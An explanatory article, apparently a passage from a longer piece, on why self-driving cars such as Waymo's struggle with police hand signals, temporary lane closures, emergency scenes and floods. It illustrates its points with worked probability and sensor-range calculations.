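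The software also has to determine whom the signal is for. An officer may hold back one line of cars while waving on another, and the direction the officer's chest and head are facing helps to show which line each signal is for. The planner has to let the signal override the traffic light and store it until the officer cancels it.

Waymo's car seems to have failed at remembering. The detectors in Vassilev and colleagues' stop-sign experiment had a similar weakness. An officer is harder to remember correctly than a sign, because the order may change while the officer is out of view. Suppose, for illustration, that officers hold a line of cars for 60 seconds on average, and that the hold is equally likely to end at any moment. The probability that the order still applies after the officer has been hidden for t seconds is

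p = e^(−t/60)

After five seconds, p is still 92 per cent, so the car should wait. If entering the junction wrongly would be 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, it should wait until p falls below about 1 per cent, which takes more than four and a half minutes. That is too long to block a road, so the car needs new evidence as well as a timer, such as the officer coming back into view, cars beside it moving off, or an answer from remote staff, who can also be wrong.

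According to 界面, the recall covers software older than an update dated 17 September 2026. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November. Waymo says the update improves the response to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel, but has not explained how.

Hogan raises two further problems. Somebody who is not an officer might wave a car through a red light, or an officer might direct a car onto a highway, one where the car is not allowed to drive. The first problem is easier to handle if the car stops for almost anyone but requires strong evidence of authority before it crosses on red. Stopping for a person without authority usually delays the car by a few seconds, while obeying that person's signal to go could cause a serious crash.

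### Why temporary layouts are difficult

Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that freeways were supposed to be the easiest roads for automated vehicles. They have no crossing traffic, few pedestrians and no traffic lights. But a car that can't determine how to proceed can often stop safely on a city street while it requests help, whereas stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. A closure also makes a freeway much less simple, because lanes end, traffic merges and people work on foot beside fast vehicles.

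Temporary layouts are also rare in training data. A car that drives all day passes thousands of ordinary lane markings and perhaps a few closures, each with its own arrangement of cones, signs and vehicles. Developers can add simulated and staged examples, but only of arrangements they have thought of. Rolling roadblocks are rarer still. Hogan, a human driver, was confused on first meeting one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car, reasoning that an officer swerving with lights on did not want to be overtaken.

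A map can make the problem worse. It is normally a reliable guide to which lanes are open, so the software has good reason to trust it, and a single cone may not be enough to change its estimate. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the lane is closed than if it is open. Suppose that a lane marked as open on the map is closed one time in 1,000, and that a cone at its edge has a ratio of 50. The ratio is not higher because cones also mark work on the shoulder or fall off trucks. These figures are illustrative and treat each cue as independent of the others:

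| Evidence | Chance that the lane is closed |
|---|---|
| Map only | 0.1% |
| Plus a cone (ratio 50) | 5% |
| Plus an illuminated arrow board (ratio 50) | 71% |
| Plus an empty lane beside queuing traffic (ratio 5) | 93% |

Each cue is weak alone, so the software has to combine them to reach the right answer. A high score for reading individual signs is therefore little evidence that it can do this. The software also has to act sensibly before it is sure. If hitting a worker would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary lane change, it should keep out of the lane even when the chance of hitting one is only 5 per cent.

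Advance notice has a much larger effect than any one cue. If the road authority has announced a closure and the car starts with a 90 per cent chance that the lane is closed, seeing a single cone raises that to 99.8 per cent. Waymo's work on identifying planned closures could improve recognition without changing the sensors, but it would not help with a crash or fire that began five minutes earlier.

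A letter from the U.S. Department of Transportation says that driverless vehicles have driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Some failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter describes these failures as one pattern, but a car that fails to recognise a flare needs a different fix from one that recognises it and does not respond.

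### What longer range could add

Longer range would help a car leave a closing lane early. At 65 mph, a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, which is enough time to find a gap and change lanes gently. If it recognises the closure only 100 metres away, it has less than three and a half seconds, and other drivers may already have filled the next lane. That could create a conflict in which the software prioritises another hazard over the cones.

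However, the range that matters is the distance at which the vehicle can recognise what it detects. At 250 metres, the points from a lidar with 0.1-degree angular resolution are about 44 centimetres apart, so only one or two might land on a standard freeway cone 71 centimetres tall. The same cone would be about 12 pixels tall in an image from a camera like those on Torc's research truck. That may be enough to recognise the cone, but to recognise the lane closure, the vehicle also has to see how the cones line up across the road.

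Signs can give a much earlier warning than either sensor. Federal guidance for freeway closures typically puts the first warning sign about a mile (1.6 kilometres) before the lane begins to close, which gives a car at 65 mph nearly a minute. Even if the car could read the sign only from 50 metres away, it would have far more time than it needed, and longer range would add only a few seconds. This assumes that the software remembers the sign and connects it with the right lane.

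In the flood, the car detected the water soon enough to slow down. Under Schoettle's assumptions for bad conditions, it would have needed about 54 metres to stop from 40 mph on a wet road. Detecting the water from further away might have allowed a gentler stop or a turn into another street, but only if the planner had acted to avoid it.

Longer sensing range would have helped least with the hidden officer, because the car was already close enough to obey the officer before something blocked its view. A second viewpoint, such as a camera at the junction or on another robotaxi, would be more useful. Police could also send the car the order to wait by radio, so that it would still apply when the officer was out of sight.
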